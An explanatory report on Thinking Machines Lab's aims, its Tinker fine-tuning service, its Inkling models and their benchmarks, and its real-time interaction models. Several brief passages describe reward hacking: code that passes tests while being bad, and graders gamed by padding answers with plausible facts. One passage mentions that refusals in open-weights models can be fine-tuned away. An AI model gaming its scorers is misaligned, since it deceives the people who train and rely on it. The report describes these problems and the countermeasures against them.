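# Thinking Machines Lab's plan for customizable, collaborative and multimodal AI

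## What does Thinking Machines Lab say it wants to build?

Thinking Machines Lab is an American company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models and runs a service for adapting them. Mira Murati, former chief technology officer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced it on 18 February 2025. It then had about 30 employees, according to Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup*. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles, lists five other co-founders, all from OpenAI: Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch, Luke Metz and John Schulman, who had also co-founded OpenAI. Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

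The lab raised $2 billion in 2025 at a $12 billion valuation, before it had released any product, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It spent the autumn of 2026 negotiating a much larger round. Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026) put the round at $5 billion to $6 billion and the lab's valuation at $40 billion or more before the new money. On 9 November, Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026) cited a Business Insider report that a $5 billion deal was close. By early December, no report had appeared that the round had closed.

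### The launch statement

Thinking Machines Lab said in its launch statement that it would work to make AI "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". It gave three reasons. Scientific understanding of the most advanced AI systems lagged behind their capabilities. Knowledge of how to train them was concentrated in a few top research labs, which the company believed limited public debate and people's ability to use AI effectively. And people still found it hard to adapt the systems to "their specific needs and values".

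"Generally capable" doesn't correspond to any gap on that list. The founders wanted raw ability as well as customization. Further down, in a passage any of the leading labs could have written, they called model intelligence the "cornerstone" of their work, promised models at the frontier in fields such as science and programming, and reasoned that the most advanced models would bring the largest benefits, including new scientific discoveries.

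In the best-known sentence of its statement, the lab wrote that instead of "focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems", which carry out tasks without a person stepping in, it wanted to build multimodal systems that work with people. The word "solely" leaves room for autonomous systems as well. Axios drew a sharper contrast between the new company and Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, both started by former OpenAI executives, which it said had pursued AI more powerful than humans "more single-mindedly". That is a fair description of a difference in emphasis, but the statement doesn't support a stronger claim.

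The founders said that current AI systems were best at programming and mathematics, and that they wanted to build AI that could adapt to the full range of human expertise. They planned to work with speech and images as well as text because this would let a system capture more of what a person means. They also said they would frequently publish technical posts, papers and code, partly to benefit the public and partly because they expected it to improve their own research culture. Axios pointed out at the time that this openness did not necessarily mean the models would be open source.

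The lab made similar commitments on safety. It said it would try to prevent misuse of its models while leaving users as much freedom as possible, pass on its methods for building safe systems, and help outside researchers with alignment (getting AI to act on the values and goals people intend) by sharing code, datasets and written specifications of how its models should behave. It also said it would measure the value its systems created in the real world, but it did not name a metric.

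### Where a model's behavior comes from

What "customizable" can mean depends on how a model's behavior is produced. A language model is a very large formula that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers inside the formula are the model's weights. Inkling, the first model the lab released, has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for any one token, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026).

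A model's weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, a program shows the model a passage and checks what probability the model gave to the token that came next. It computes an error from this, normally the negative logarithm of the probability. A probability of 0.1 for the right token gives an error of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The program works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers it. Inkling's pretraining used 45 trillion tokens. The model acquires grammar, knowledge and manners because they help reduce the error, and no one writes facts or rules into it by hand.

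Fine-tuning, also called post-training, takes the weights of an existing model and trains them further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material. In the simplest version, the material consists of requests paired with good responses, and the program adjusts the weights to make such responses more likely.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from example answers. Something scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the model's weights to make the behavior in the higher-scoring ones more likely. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* describes this as learning by trial and error. The score can come from a person, an automatic test or another model. The lab used RL on hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks to train its newest model, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).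 Part of the score came from testing whether the code ran correctly. Because bad code can still pass a test, a second AI system also graded how the model had gone about the work in many tasks.

The makers of all major chatbots have fine-tuned them in this way. Thinking Machines Lab proposes that customers should do this kind of fine-tuning too.

Whether they can depends on who holds the weights. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the weights stay on the maker's computers and customers send requests and get back responses. A model has open weights when anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and change it. The data and code used to produce the weights may still be secret, so open weights alone don't make a model fully open source. Open weights appeal to businesses because they give them control over confidential records, which can stay in-house, and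 over the model, which no supplier can withdraw or alter.

A company that releases a model's weights gives up control of the model. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that release is irreversible and that a model's refusals offer no lasting protection against misuse, because users can fine-tune them away. The paper describes an intermediate arrangement in which the provider hosts the weights and lets customers fine-tune them there, so the provider can watch for abuse and cut off access. The lab thinks this captures most of the benefits of openness. However, customers do not possess the models they fine-tune.

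Finally, "multimodal" refers to the kinds of material a model can take in or produce. A multimodal model can, for example, work from the recording of a phone call, which preserves the hesitation and tone that a text-only model would miss in a transcript. The term covers different abilities. Inkling reasons over text, images and audio, but a person still sends it something and waits for the reply. Listening and speaking at the same time, as people do on the telephone, is a separate technical problem, and the lab has built another kind of model for it.

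### Telling a model and training it

Suppose an insurer wants AI to make a first assessment of water-damage claims. Its quickest option is to write a prompt, which is text that the model reads before it answers. The insurer tells the model to pay small claims at once if they include a plumber's invoice, send any claim involving mold to a specialist, and ask for photographs if the customer's dates are inconsistent. It can also attach the whole claims manual, because current models accept very long prompts (Inkling takes up to a million tokens). The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so without it the model would treat the next claim as any general-purpose assistant would.

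One advantage of prompting is that it is quick to update. If the rule on mold changes, someone can edit a sentence the same day. But experienced adjusters know things that are not in the manual. They can tell from a photograph that a stain is older than the customer claims, or from a letter that a policyholder is confused rather than dishonest, and they would struggle to write down how they know.

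To train the model, the insurer would fine-tune it on several thousand past claims, along with what its best adjusters decided and why. Each case shifts the weights a little toward the adjusters' way of deciding, including the parts nobody has put into words. The insurer could then use reinforcement learning, in which the model assesses closed claims without seeing the outcome and gets a higher score when its decision matches the one that held up on review. After training, a short prompt is enough because the adjusters' habits are already in the weights.

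Training costs more than writing instructions, and it can go wrong in ways a prompt cannot. If the adjusters were too hard on claims from one part of town, the model will learn that bias. If its score counts only money saved, it will learn to deny claims. When policy changes, the insurer has to train the model again or use new instructions to override what it learned. In practice the insurer would probably do both, using training for judgment that rarely changes and the prompt for current rules.

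Thinking Machines Lab makes a stronger case for training. In its mission essay, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, it argues that when users rely on prompts, "surface properties change while the deeper habits remain". Its announcement of Inkling included a demonstration, a model that never uses the letter "e". The lab reports that prompting alone could not reliably achieve this, so it asked Inkling to fine-tune itself. Inkling wrote the training examples and the test, ran the job and loaded the new weights, after which its answers had no "e" in them. The example shows that training can fix a habit that instructions can't reliably change. But avoiding a letter goes against nearly everything a model has learned about spelling, and most business rules don't require such a change. To find out how much training would improve on a well-written prompt, the insurer would have to try both on its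 own claims.

### What the lab has released

For its first seven months the company had a statement and no product. Since then it has brought out the following:

- **1 October 2025: Tinker.** A paid service on which customers fine-tune models using the lab's computers, and the company's first commercial offering, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025). It began as a private test, free of charge at first, as Crouse (2025), in *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product*, reported. At this stage customers could adapt only other organizations' open models.
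- **11 May 2026: interaction models.** A research preview of models that take in audio, video and text continuously and respond in real time, which the lab set out in Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026).
- **10 July 2026: the mission essay**, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*.
- **15 July 2026: Inkling.** The lab's first open-weights model, which it trained from scratch and offered as a base for customization. The company said plainly that it was not the strongest model available.
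- **30 July 2026: Inkling-Small.** An open-weights model about a quarter of Inkling's size with comparable performance, by the account in Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026).
- **5 November 2026: Inkling 2 Small.** The start of a second generation. The lab first offered it with closed weights through Tinker, and said it intended to open them the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. Until then customers could fine-tune the model but could not download the result.

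### From "customizable" to "human will and judgment"

The company has changed how it describes its purpose. In February 2025 it said it wanted AI to be understood, customizable and capable. Since July 2026 it has said its mission is to build AI that "extends human will and judgment". The phrase comes from its mission essay, and the lab repeated it when it released Inkling and again in its post on open weights.

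In the essay, the company commits to training strong models, giving people tools to customize them, building interfaces through which people can steer the work as it happens, and publishing research. All four were there at the launch in some form, but the lab now gives different reasons for them. The launch statement presented customization as a response to a practical complaint, that AI is hard to fit to one's needs. The essay presents it as a way for people to decide what AI does. AI can do more every day, the lab writes, "but deciding what it should do is up to us", and it argues that people can only decide well if they stay in contact with the work and can shape the models they work with. The lab first said that publishing research would serve science and the public, and now says that the power to shape AI depends on understanding how it is made.

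The new wording also makes it harder to hold the company accountable. Anyone can check whether a customer can change a model's weights, but it is much harder to tell whether a claims department's judgment has improved after a year of working with AI. The lab concedes that it cannot measure this alone and that each organization will have to judge for itself.

The lab's position on autonomy has changed less than its language might suggest. The essay states, as any automation company might, "What a machine does reliably on its own, it should do." When presenting its interaction models, the lab also called autonomous interfaces "valuable", but objected that most real work does not allow people to specify everything in advance and walk away. When it introduced Inkling 2 Small in November, it singled out the model's improvement in "long-horizon autonomous work", meaning long tasks the model carries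 out alone.

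## How can a business train a model of its own?

In 2025, when Thinking Machines Lab still had no product, the technology news site The Information reported that the company planned to build AI models around the metrics its clients use to run their businesses. According to The Decoder's summary, *What did former CTO Mira Murati see at OpenAI that made her*, the lab would train the models with reinforcement learning (RL), charge a premium for them, and start with fields such as customer service, investment banking and retail. Investors called the plan "RL for businesses", a label also used in Analytics India Magazine's *Murati’s Startup Bets on ‘RL for Business’ After Raising $2 Bn*. The Information also reported that the lab was saving time by combining layers from several open-source models, and that the team had discussed a consumer chatbot to compete with ChatGPT.

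The lab has since started selling part of this. Its fine-tuning service, Tinker, lets customers train a model against any score they can compute, which could be a business measure. But the lab sells a training service rather than the finished industry models The Information described, and customers have to work out what to reward. The lab also trained its Inkling models from scratch instead of assembling them from other models' layers, although it began Inkling's post-training with text generated by open models such as the Chinese Kimi K2.5. It has not released a consumer chatbot.

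### Tinker's four functions

Tinker opened to all developers on 12 December 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. A customer writes an ordinary program, runs it on an ordinary computer, and has it call the lab's machines over the internet. In Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the company describes four functions that the program can call:

1. `sample` makes the model generate text with its current weights.
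2. `forward_backward` runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each trainable weight, and how strongly.
3. `optim_step` uses the gradient to change the weights.
4. `save_state` stores the state of the training so that the customer can resume it later.

None of these functions is specific to insurance or law. The customer supplies the examples, the formula for the error, any rewards, and the loop that calls the functions in order and controls when training stops. The lab runs the graphics processors (GPUs), divides the work among them, recovers from failures and stores the saved versions of the model. The insurer from the earlier example could do its supervised training with a short loop that sends a batch of old claims and the adjusters' decisions to `forward_backward`, calls `optim_step`, and repeats.

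A business has to send its examples to the lab's computers. The lab says that customers own all their content on Tinker and that it never trains on that content. It has also added audit logs and private network connections for cautious industries. Tinker's first users were AI researchers who knew how to train models but didn't want to manage GPUs. Businesses came later, and their demands have led the lab to focus more on speed, security and running the finished models.

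### One step of reinforcement learning

For example, *Tinker RL 测试(含代码库)* (ninehills, 2025) describes a small test in which a Chinese blogger used Tinker to train a model on a number puzzle, where the model must combine four given numbers to reach a target. With 90, 48, 12 and 12 and a target of 88, one solution is 90 − 48 / (12 + 12).

Suppose the program calls `sample` four times on this puzzle and checks the arithmetic. The first and fourth answers are right and the other two are wrong, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The program subtracts the average from each reward, which leaves +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. It then asks `forward_backward` for the gradient of this error, where p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities the model gives to the four answers:

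error = −(0.5 log p₁ − 0.5 log p₂ − 0.5 log p₃ + 0.5 log p₄)

Lowering the error means making the first and fourth answers more likely and the second and third less likely. `optim_step` adjusts the weights slightly to do this, and the program then goes on to new puzzles.

Subtracting the average makes a rare success count for more. If only one answer in four had been right, the average would have been 0.25, so the right answer would have received +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all four had been wrong, every difference would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the puzzle. This kind of training can therefore improve only a model that already succeeds at least occasionally, which is one reason the choice of starting model matters so much.

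ninehills used 64 puzzles per step with four attempts at each, for 200 steps, or 51,200 attempts in all. The starting model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion weights and solved 42% of the puzzles before training. Afterwards it did better than Qwen3-235B, a relative almost 60 times its size. The run took about four hours and cost $45. A puzzle whose answers a program can check perfectly is about the most favorable case there is, though, and few business tasks look like it.

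### A small add-on to a large model

Tinker keeps the cost down with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. A matrix that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into another list of the same length contains 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them.

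LoRA adds two thin matrices, A and B, beside the big original matrix, W. A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 32, and B expands those 32 back to 4,096. If x is the incoming list, the output changes from Wx to Wx + B(Ax). Each thin matrix has 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 numbers, so the pair has 262,144, one sixty-fourth as many as W. The 32, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be, because the whole correction has to pass through those 32 numbers. B normally starts as all zeros, so the customized model initially matches the original exactly.

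Because the base model never changes, many customers can share one copy of it while each trains a separate add-on. The lab found that LoRA rivals full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, according to Built In. A dataset of several thousand insurance claims would fall well within that range, but the billions of words used to teach a model an unfamiliar language might not.

For Inkling 2 Small, the lab charges $1.50 per million training tokens for examples of up to 64,000 tokens and twice that for the longest ones, according to the Chinese technology news article *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (智东西, 2026). At the lower rate, three passes over 5,000 claims of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $45. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model also has to generate its attempts. For most companies, the expensive part will probably be the staff time needed to collect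 good examples and decide what a good answer is.

### Results from customers and independent users

Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, has used Tinker since its launch. It described its work in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026. The company used RL to train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions about whether some event would happen before a given date. The model received a higher reward when it had put more probability on the actual outcome. In Mantic's system, separate AI agents first research each question and pass their findings to the forecasting model.

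On questions from a 2025 tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8. Perfect foresight would score 100, and answering 50% every time would score 0. Most such events don't happen, though, so answering 18.8% to every question would have scored 22.3. Training raised the model's margin above that baseline from 16.3 points to 23.5, an increase of about 44%. This put it only marginally ahead of the best general models of the time. Mantic also found that its model's forecasts differed usefully from theirs, and that it and xAI's Grok 4 contributed most to the best-performing combination of several models.

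Academic work outside the lab supports the idea that training on the task can make up for a model's smaller size. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used RL to train a model with 8 billion weights on questions generated from daily news. The trained model forecast about as well as gpt-oss-120b, Mantic's starting model, which is roughly fifteen times larger.

Another attempt went less well. In *scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for ai forecasting*, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong describes customizing o4-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and entering it in a Metaculus tournament, where it lost overall to a simpler system. It did better on questions with numerical answers (14.59 points against 9.25) but worse on yes-or-no questions (−0.7 against 2.4), the kind on which Mantic had gained. The contributor warns that the sample was small.

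Another developer, in *inkling-calibration*, used Tinker to train Inkling to estimate a poker hand's chance of winning. A poker-solving program supplied the correct values. Before training, the model overrated weak hands by 12 to 15 percentage points, and training did not fix that. But the run lasted only three to five steps, compared with 200 for ninehills, so it is a weak test of the method.

Thinking Machines Lab claims more broadly that business customers have trained models that beat the leading general models at the customers' own tasks, in areas including financial judgment, hardware design and audio analysis. This is a seller's account of its customers, and companies whose projects failed have little reason to publish. Mantic's post is more useful because it gives a starting score and a floor.

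### Inkling as a base

Customers can train any of a few dozen open models on Tinker, so the lab's own models compete with other developers' models. When Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, it recommended the model as a base because of its breadth but acknowledged that stronger models existed. Benchmark scores that the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared in *inkling architecture benchmark notes* support that acknowledgment. Inkling scored higher than the Chinese open-weights model GLM-5.2 at following instructions (79.8 against 73.3) but much lower on a test of command-line work (63.8 against 82.7). Raschka cautioned that small gaps are hard to interpret when different groups run the tests in different ways.

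The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many such tests into one index. In July it gave Inkling 41 points and the smaller Inkling-Small 40 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It has since moved to a harder version, used in the table, on which Inkling-Small scores 13. The table's figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) and *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), except the score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 智东西 reported as the highest for any open-weights model on 6 November.

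| Model | Weights in total | Index score | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 13 | $0.20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 20 | $0.59 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 31 | $1.18 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 20 | $3.53 |
| GPT-6 Luna | not public | 28 | $0.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not public | 31 | $7.77 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 46 | – |

The second generation is a large improvement. With its weights open, Inkling 2 Small would rank first among open-weights models from outside China. It does especially well on long office tasks involving spreadsheets, presentations and memos, where Artificial Analysis rated it above Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort. It also gives fewer false answers than Inkling-Small, mainly because it declines to answer more questions.

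Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 15 points ahead, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna comes within three points of Inkling 2 Small at about an eighth of the cost. The lab's launch post also left out some of the weaker results. *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, counted 17 rows of results that appear only in the model's technical documentation. They include 13.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another command-line test, where two comparable Chinese models score higher. The forum post also found that Korean text takes about 31% more tokens than it did with Inkling-Small. At Tinker's prices, training on Korean text and using the model for Korean through the lab's serverless service therefore cost more than before, though reading and generating Korean text through the training interface still costs less.

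Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini with open weights on 20 November. The model runs on a laptop, according to the lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), so it suits a different kind of buyer.

The lab also wants its models to do some of the customizing. In one demonstration, which 智东西 describes, Inkling 2 Small had 12 hours and $500 to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to predict series of numbers such as temperatures and visits to Wikipedia pages. It wrote its own test, prepared the data, and fixed an error that had given eight supposedly independent forecasts the same random seed. It tried reinforcement learning, but the forecasts became overconfident and less accurate, so it went back to supervised training with more recent data. The work took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426, and lowered the small model's error on data from later months by about 15%.

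No person stepped in, which might matter more than any index to a company without machine-learning staff. But this was a single run that the lab chose to publish, on a task that the data company Proximal had built for it. The 15% is relative to an untrained 4-billion-weight model, a weak baseline because standard statistical methods already forecast temperatures and web traffic well. On PostTrainBench, which measures how well AI agents train other models, Thinking Machines Lab reports 31.9% for Inkling 2 Small, roughly the same as Kimi K3 and below GLM-5.3-Flash's 36.8%.

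### When the next general model arrives

A company that spends three months customizing a model may find that a new general model does the job better without extra training. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, has faced this problem repeatedly and published its models' scores, so its record is a good test of the objection. It built most of its custom models from Kimi, using its own training system, so the results bear on customization in general more than on Tinker.

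*SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, July 2026) reported that Cognition had raised Kimi K2.7's score on FrontierCode, Cognition's coding test, from 30.1% to 42.3%. By September, Kimi K3 scored 44.2% without any customization by Cognition, and it beat SWE-1.7, the customized K2.7, on all four tests in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Cognition then customized K3 and gained five or six points on many of the tests. Kimi K3.1 followed. The scores below, in percent, are from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026).

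| Test | SWE-2 (customized) | Kimi K3.1 (general) | SWE-2.1 (customized) | Claude Opus 5.5 (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2 | 59.7 | 50.0 | 65.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1 | 19.9 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| ProgramBench | 17.0 | 31.5 | 44.0 | 65.0 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 63.7 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 77.4 |
| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 32.5 | 38.8 | 54.9 | 73.1 |

The new Kimi outscored the customized SWE-2 on four of the five tests. Cognition then went back to the older K3 and trained it further, and the resulting model outscored the new Kimi on four of five, though Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher than all of these models.

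Something similar happened faster with the lab's own models. On 4 November, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) presented a customized version of Inkling-Small. Training raised its score from 0.9% to 20.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 3.2% to 24.0% on FrontierCode 2.0, as large a gain as any shown from an Inkling base. The next day the lab released Inkling 2 Small, which scored higher on FrontierCode (25.4%) without customization, though lower on Terminal-Bench. The comparison is not quite fair to Cognition's model because Inkling 2 Small has about twice as many weights, but that difference would not matter to a customer choosing between the two.

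So the objection holds for any single customized model, at least in programming. It applies less to a company that keeps its examples and scoring program and trains again when a better base model appears. This is roughly Thinking Machines Lab's answer. The lab describes customers "evolving" their models as they learn, and it has put several new open models on Tinker the day they came out.

The lab's best evidence is an investment-analysis test that used public data from companies' earnings calls. The lab trained several models for 200 steps each with the same data and algorithm, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and averaged the Inkling models' results over three runs. Inkling 2 Small needed only 75 steps to reach the level Inkling-Small had reached after 200, and it finished higher. A customer who had built that dataset for Inkling-Small could have switched to Inkling 2 Small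 and gotten better results with less training. However, the lab chose the task and ran the test itself.

Price is another reason to customize. Cognition's SWE-2 scored within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on one coding test at 64% lower cost. Databricks, which sells a competing customization service, says that it has used RL to build cheaper custom models for its own products, and that the cost of running general models has begun to grow unsustainably for many uses. For a task repeated millions of times, a model that is slightly worse than the best but far cheaper may be the sensible choice.

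It is also unusually hard to stay ahead in programming, because every leading lab trains its general models heavily on code. No one competes as hard on assessing water damage, so a customized claims model would probably keep its lead for longer, but no one has published a record like Cognition's for that kind of work.

### Work that is hard to score

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for every attempt, and many companies don't have one. Forecasts are easy to score because, once the outcome is known, the calculation requires no judgment. *Forecasting with RL*, a Thinking Machines Lab recipe for Tinker users, bases the reward on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better.

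The measures in The Information's report, such as revenue and customer retention, are harder to use as rewards. Whether a customer stays with a bank depends on interest rates, competitors and many conversations, and the bank finds out only months later. It would be very hard to tell which of four replies to one complaint deserved a reward of 1. Mantic trained on resolved questions and ninehills on arithmetic. Neither used revenue or customer retention as a reward, so the original idea of "RL for businesses" remains largely untested in public.

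One way around the problem is to have another AI model do the scoring. When training Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab used a grader that compared each answer with a checklist. The lab acknowledges that models can exploit such a checklist by including many plausible facts, some of which may match an item. It added a second grader that looked up each factual claim on the web and penalized false ones. A business training a model to write good letters to customers would need similar defenses, and someone there would have to keep reading the letters.

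A business can also train a model on examples instead of a score. The lab's recipes include self-distillation fine-tuning, a method from researchers at MIT. Ordinary supervised training teaches the model to copy an expert's answer word for word. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer and learns to match the probabilities given by a copy of itself that has also seen the expert's example. This lets the model learn from the expert while staying close to the way it already writes.

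In a chart that Thinking Machines Lab published, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights used software tools correctly 42.9% of the time before training, 63.2% after ordinary supervised training and 70.6% after self-distillation. Ordinary training accounted for most of the gain, and self-distillation added 7.4 points. The result covers only one older, small model and one kind of task. But self-distillation needed only demonstrations, and the insurer has years of those in its closed files.

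## How are people meant to work with the AI while it is working?

Fine-tuning shapes a model before it starts a job. If the insurer's trained model misreads a new claim, an adjuster who notices needs a way to correct it, preferably before it finishes. Thinking Machines Lab argues that today's chatbots barely allow this. It wrote in May 2026 that AI companies often treat working alone as a model's most important ability, and that people drop out "because the interface has no room for them", even where the work still needs them.

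### The case against the text box

According to Thinking Machines Lab, users can't state all their requirements in advance in most real work. An insurance adjuster might ask for a summary of a claim, hear the first few sentences, and then realize that the dates matter more than the costs. Chatbots handle this badly because they work in turns. A chatbot does nothing until the user has finished typing or speaking, and it takes in nothing new while it generates a reply. The adjuster can stop the reply and start over, but can't redirect it with a word or by pointing at something. In its mission essay, the lab calls the channel between people and AI "a small text box and a long wait". It also compares working in turns to settling a crucial disagreement by email.

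The lab quotes another developer's documentation for a leading model, which reported that the benefits were less clear when people worked with the model at the keyboard, partly because some found it too slow. Long autonomous runs brought out more of its coding ability. The lab takes this as a sign that developers haven't built models for interactive use, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that in programming a person who stays involved often just slows the model down.

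The lab also criticizes how the field measures progress. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes on its own half the time. The lab expects time horizons to keep growing, but objects that they measure "only what AI is capable of on its own" and leave out what a person and a machine could do together.

### What the time horizon shows

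METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known chart of time horizons. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve in which a model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every four months on METR's original chart, an eightfold increase in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and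 becoming harder to measure. If someone can hand over a long task and check the result at the end, being able to talk to the model while it works doesn't add much.

The growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong, the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 hours to 23. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going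 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The kind of task matters more for the lab's argument. Newsroom America reported that models did worse on the work in METR's update that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where attempts are easy to score.

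There is also a dispute about how well the chart carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projected time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. The projection for 1 September was 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). However, Naam derived the projection from models' scores on a broader capability index, so the result is stronger evidence against extrapolations from METR's chart than against METR's own measurements. The comparison also uses almost no data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead.

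If the short figures are roughly right, people will need to step in often, as the lab expects, but they could do so in writing. To justify speech and video, the lab also has to show that people convey things by talking and pointing that they would leave out of a typed message. That seems plausible when someone is describing a water stain on a ceiling, and much less so when they are describing a bug in a billing program.

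The lab's essay exempts chess and mathematics from the need for human involvement, because their goals are fixed and can be stated, and there is no hidden knowledge. Programming comes close when good tests exist. If a model has a 50% chance of success and a program can check the answer, four independent attempts would produce at least one success about 94% of the time. The real rate would be lower, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. No program can check a letter to a family whose house has flooded, but an insurance adjuster who knows the family may see from the first sentence that the tone is wrong.

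Live collaboration also takes up the person's time. An adjuster can leave ten models running on ten claims, but can talk with only one at a time. For thousands of routine claims, the insurer would do better to train the model well and let it work on its own. The lab's case for collaboration applies to unusual claims, or to working out the rules for routine ones.

### Five slices a second

The voice assistants most people know combine several programs. ByteByteGo's *Inside Thinking Machines' Interaction Models* describes a typical design, in which one program detects the pause that marks the end of the user's speech, a second transcribes the speech, a language model writes a reply, and a fourth program reads it aloud. A dialog manager coordinates them. The pause detector responds only to sound and is far less capable than the language model, so a request such as "interrupt me when I say something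 wrong" causes trouble. The detector can't recognize a mistake, and the language model, which might, receives nothing until the user stops talking.

Thinking Machines Lab moved the timing of conversation into the model itself. Its first interaction model, TML-Interaction-Small, divides time into 200-millisecond slices, which the lab calls micro-turns. In each one, the model processes 200 milliseconds of incoming sound, video and text and generates 200 milliseconds of speech, text or silence. Input and output alternate in one long sequence of tokens, so the model has access to both its own recent speech and the user's, and the system doesn't need to determine whose turn it is.

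Silence takes up time slices as well, so the model can track how much time has passed. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the example of a laboratory worker who asks the model to alert them if a chemical reaction takes longer than the last one. The worker doesn't have to supply any timestamps.

Many multimodal systems pass sound and images through large, separately trained networks called encoders before the main model receives them. The lab's system does much less processing beforehand. It converts sound into measurements of the strength of each frequency band, rounded to a limited number of levels. It cuts images into squares of 40 by 40 pixels, and a small network turns each square into numbers the main model can use. Another component turns the model's output into speech. The lab trained all of these parts together from scratch, which lets the main model learn for itself what matters in a voice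 or a picture.

Short slices are hard to process efficiently because existing software handles a few large requests better than many tiny ones. The lab therefore keeps each conversation in the graphics processor's memory and adds each new slice to the end. It contributed a version of this method to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

The interaction model has to produce something every fifth of a second, so it can't pause for a minute to reason. The lab therefore pairs it with a slower background model that reasons, searches the web and uses other tools. When a question needs this, the interaction model passes on the whole conversation instead of a single query. It then keeps talking with the user and works the results into the conversation as they arrive.

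Neither half of the design is entirely new. Moshi and a few other small speech models already listen and speak at once, as the lab acknowledges, and other companies also pair a quick voice model with a slow reasoning one. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts the lab's system with Vocal Bridge, which connects separately trained models. Vocal Bridge can combine any voice model with any reasoning model and needs no training, but it still works in turns and is no faster than the voice model it relies on. (The article discloses that AI Fund, an investor with the same founder as DeepLearning.AI, backs Vocal Bridge.)

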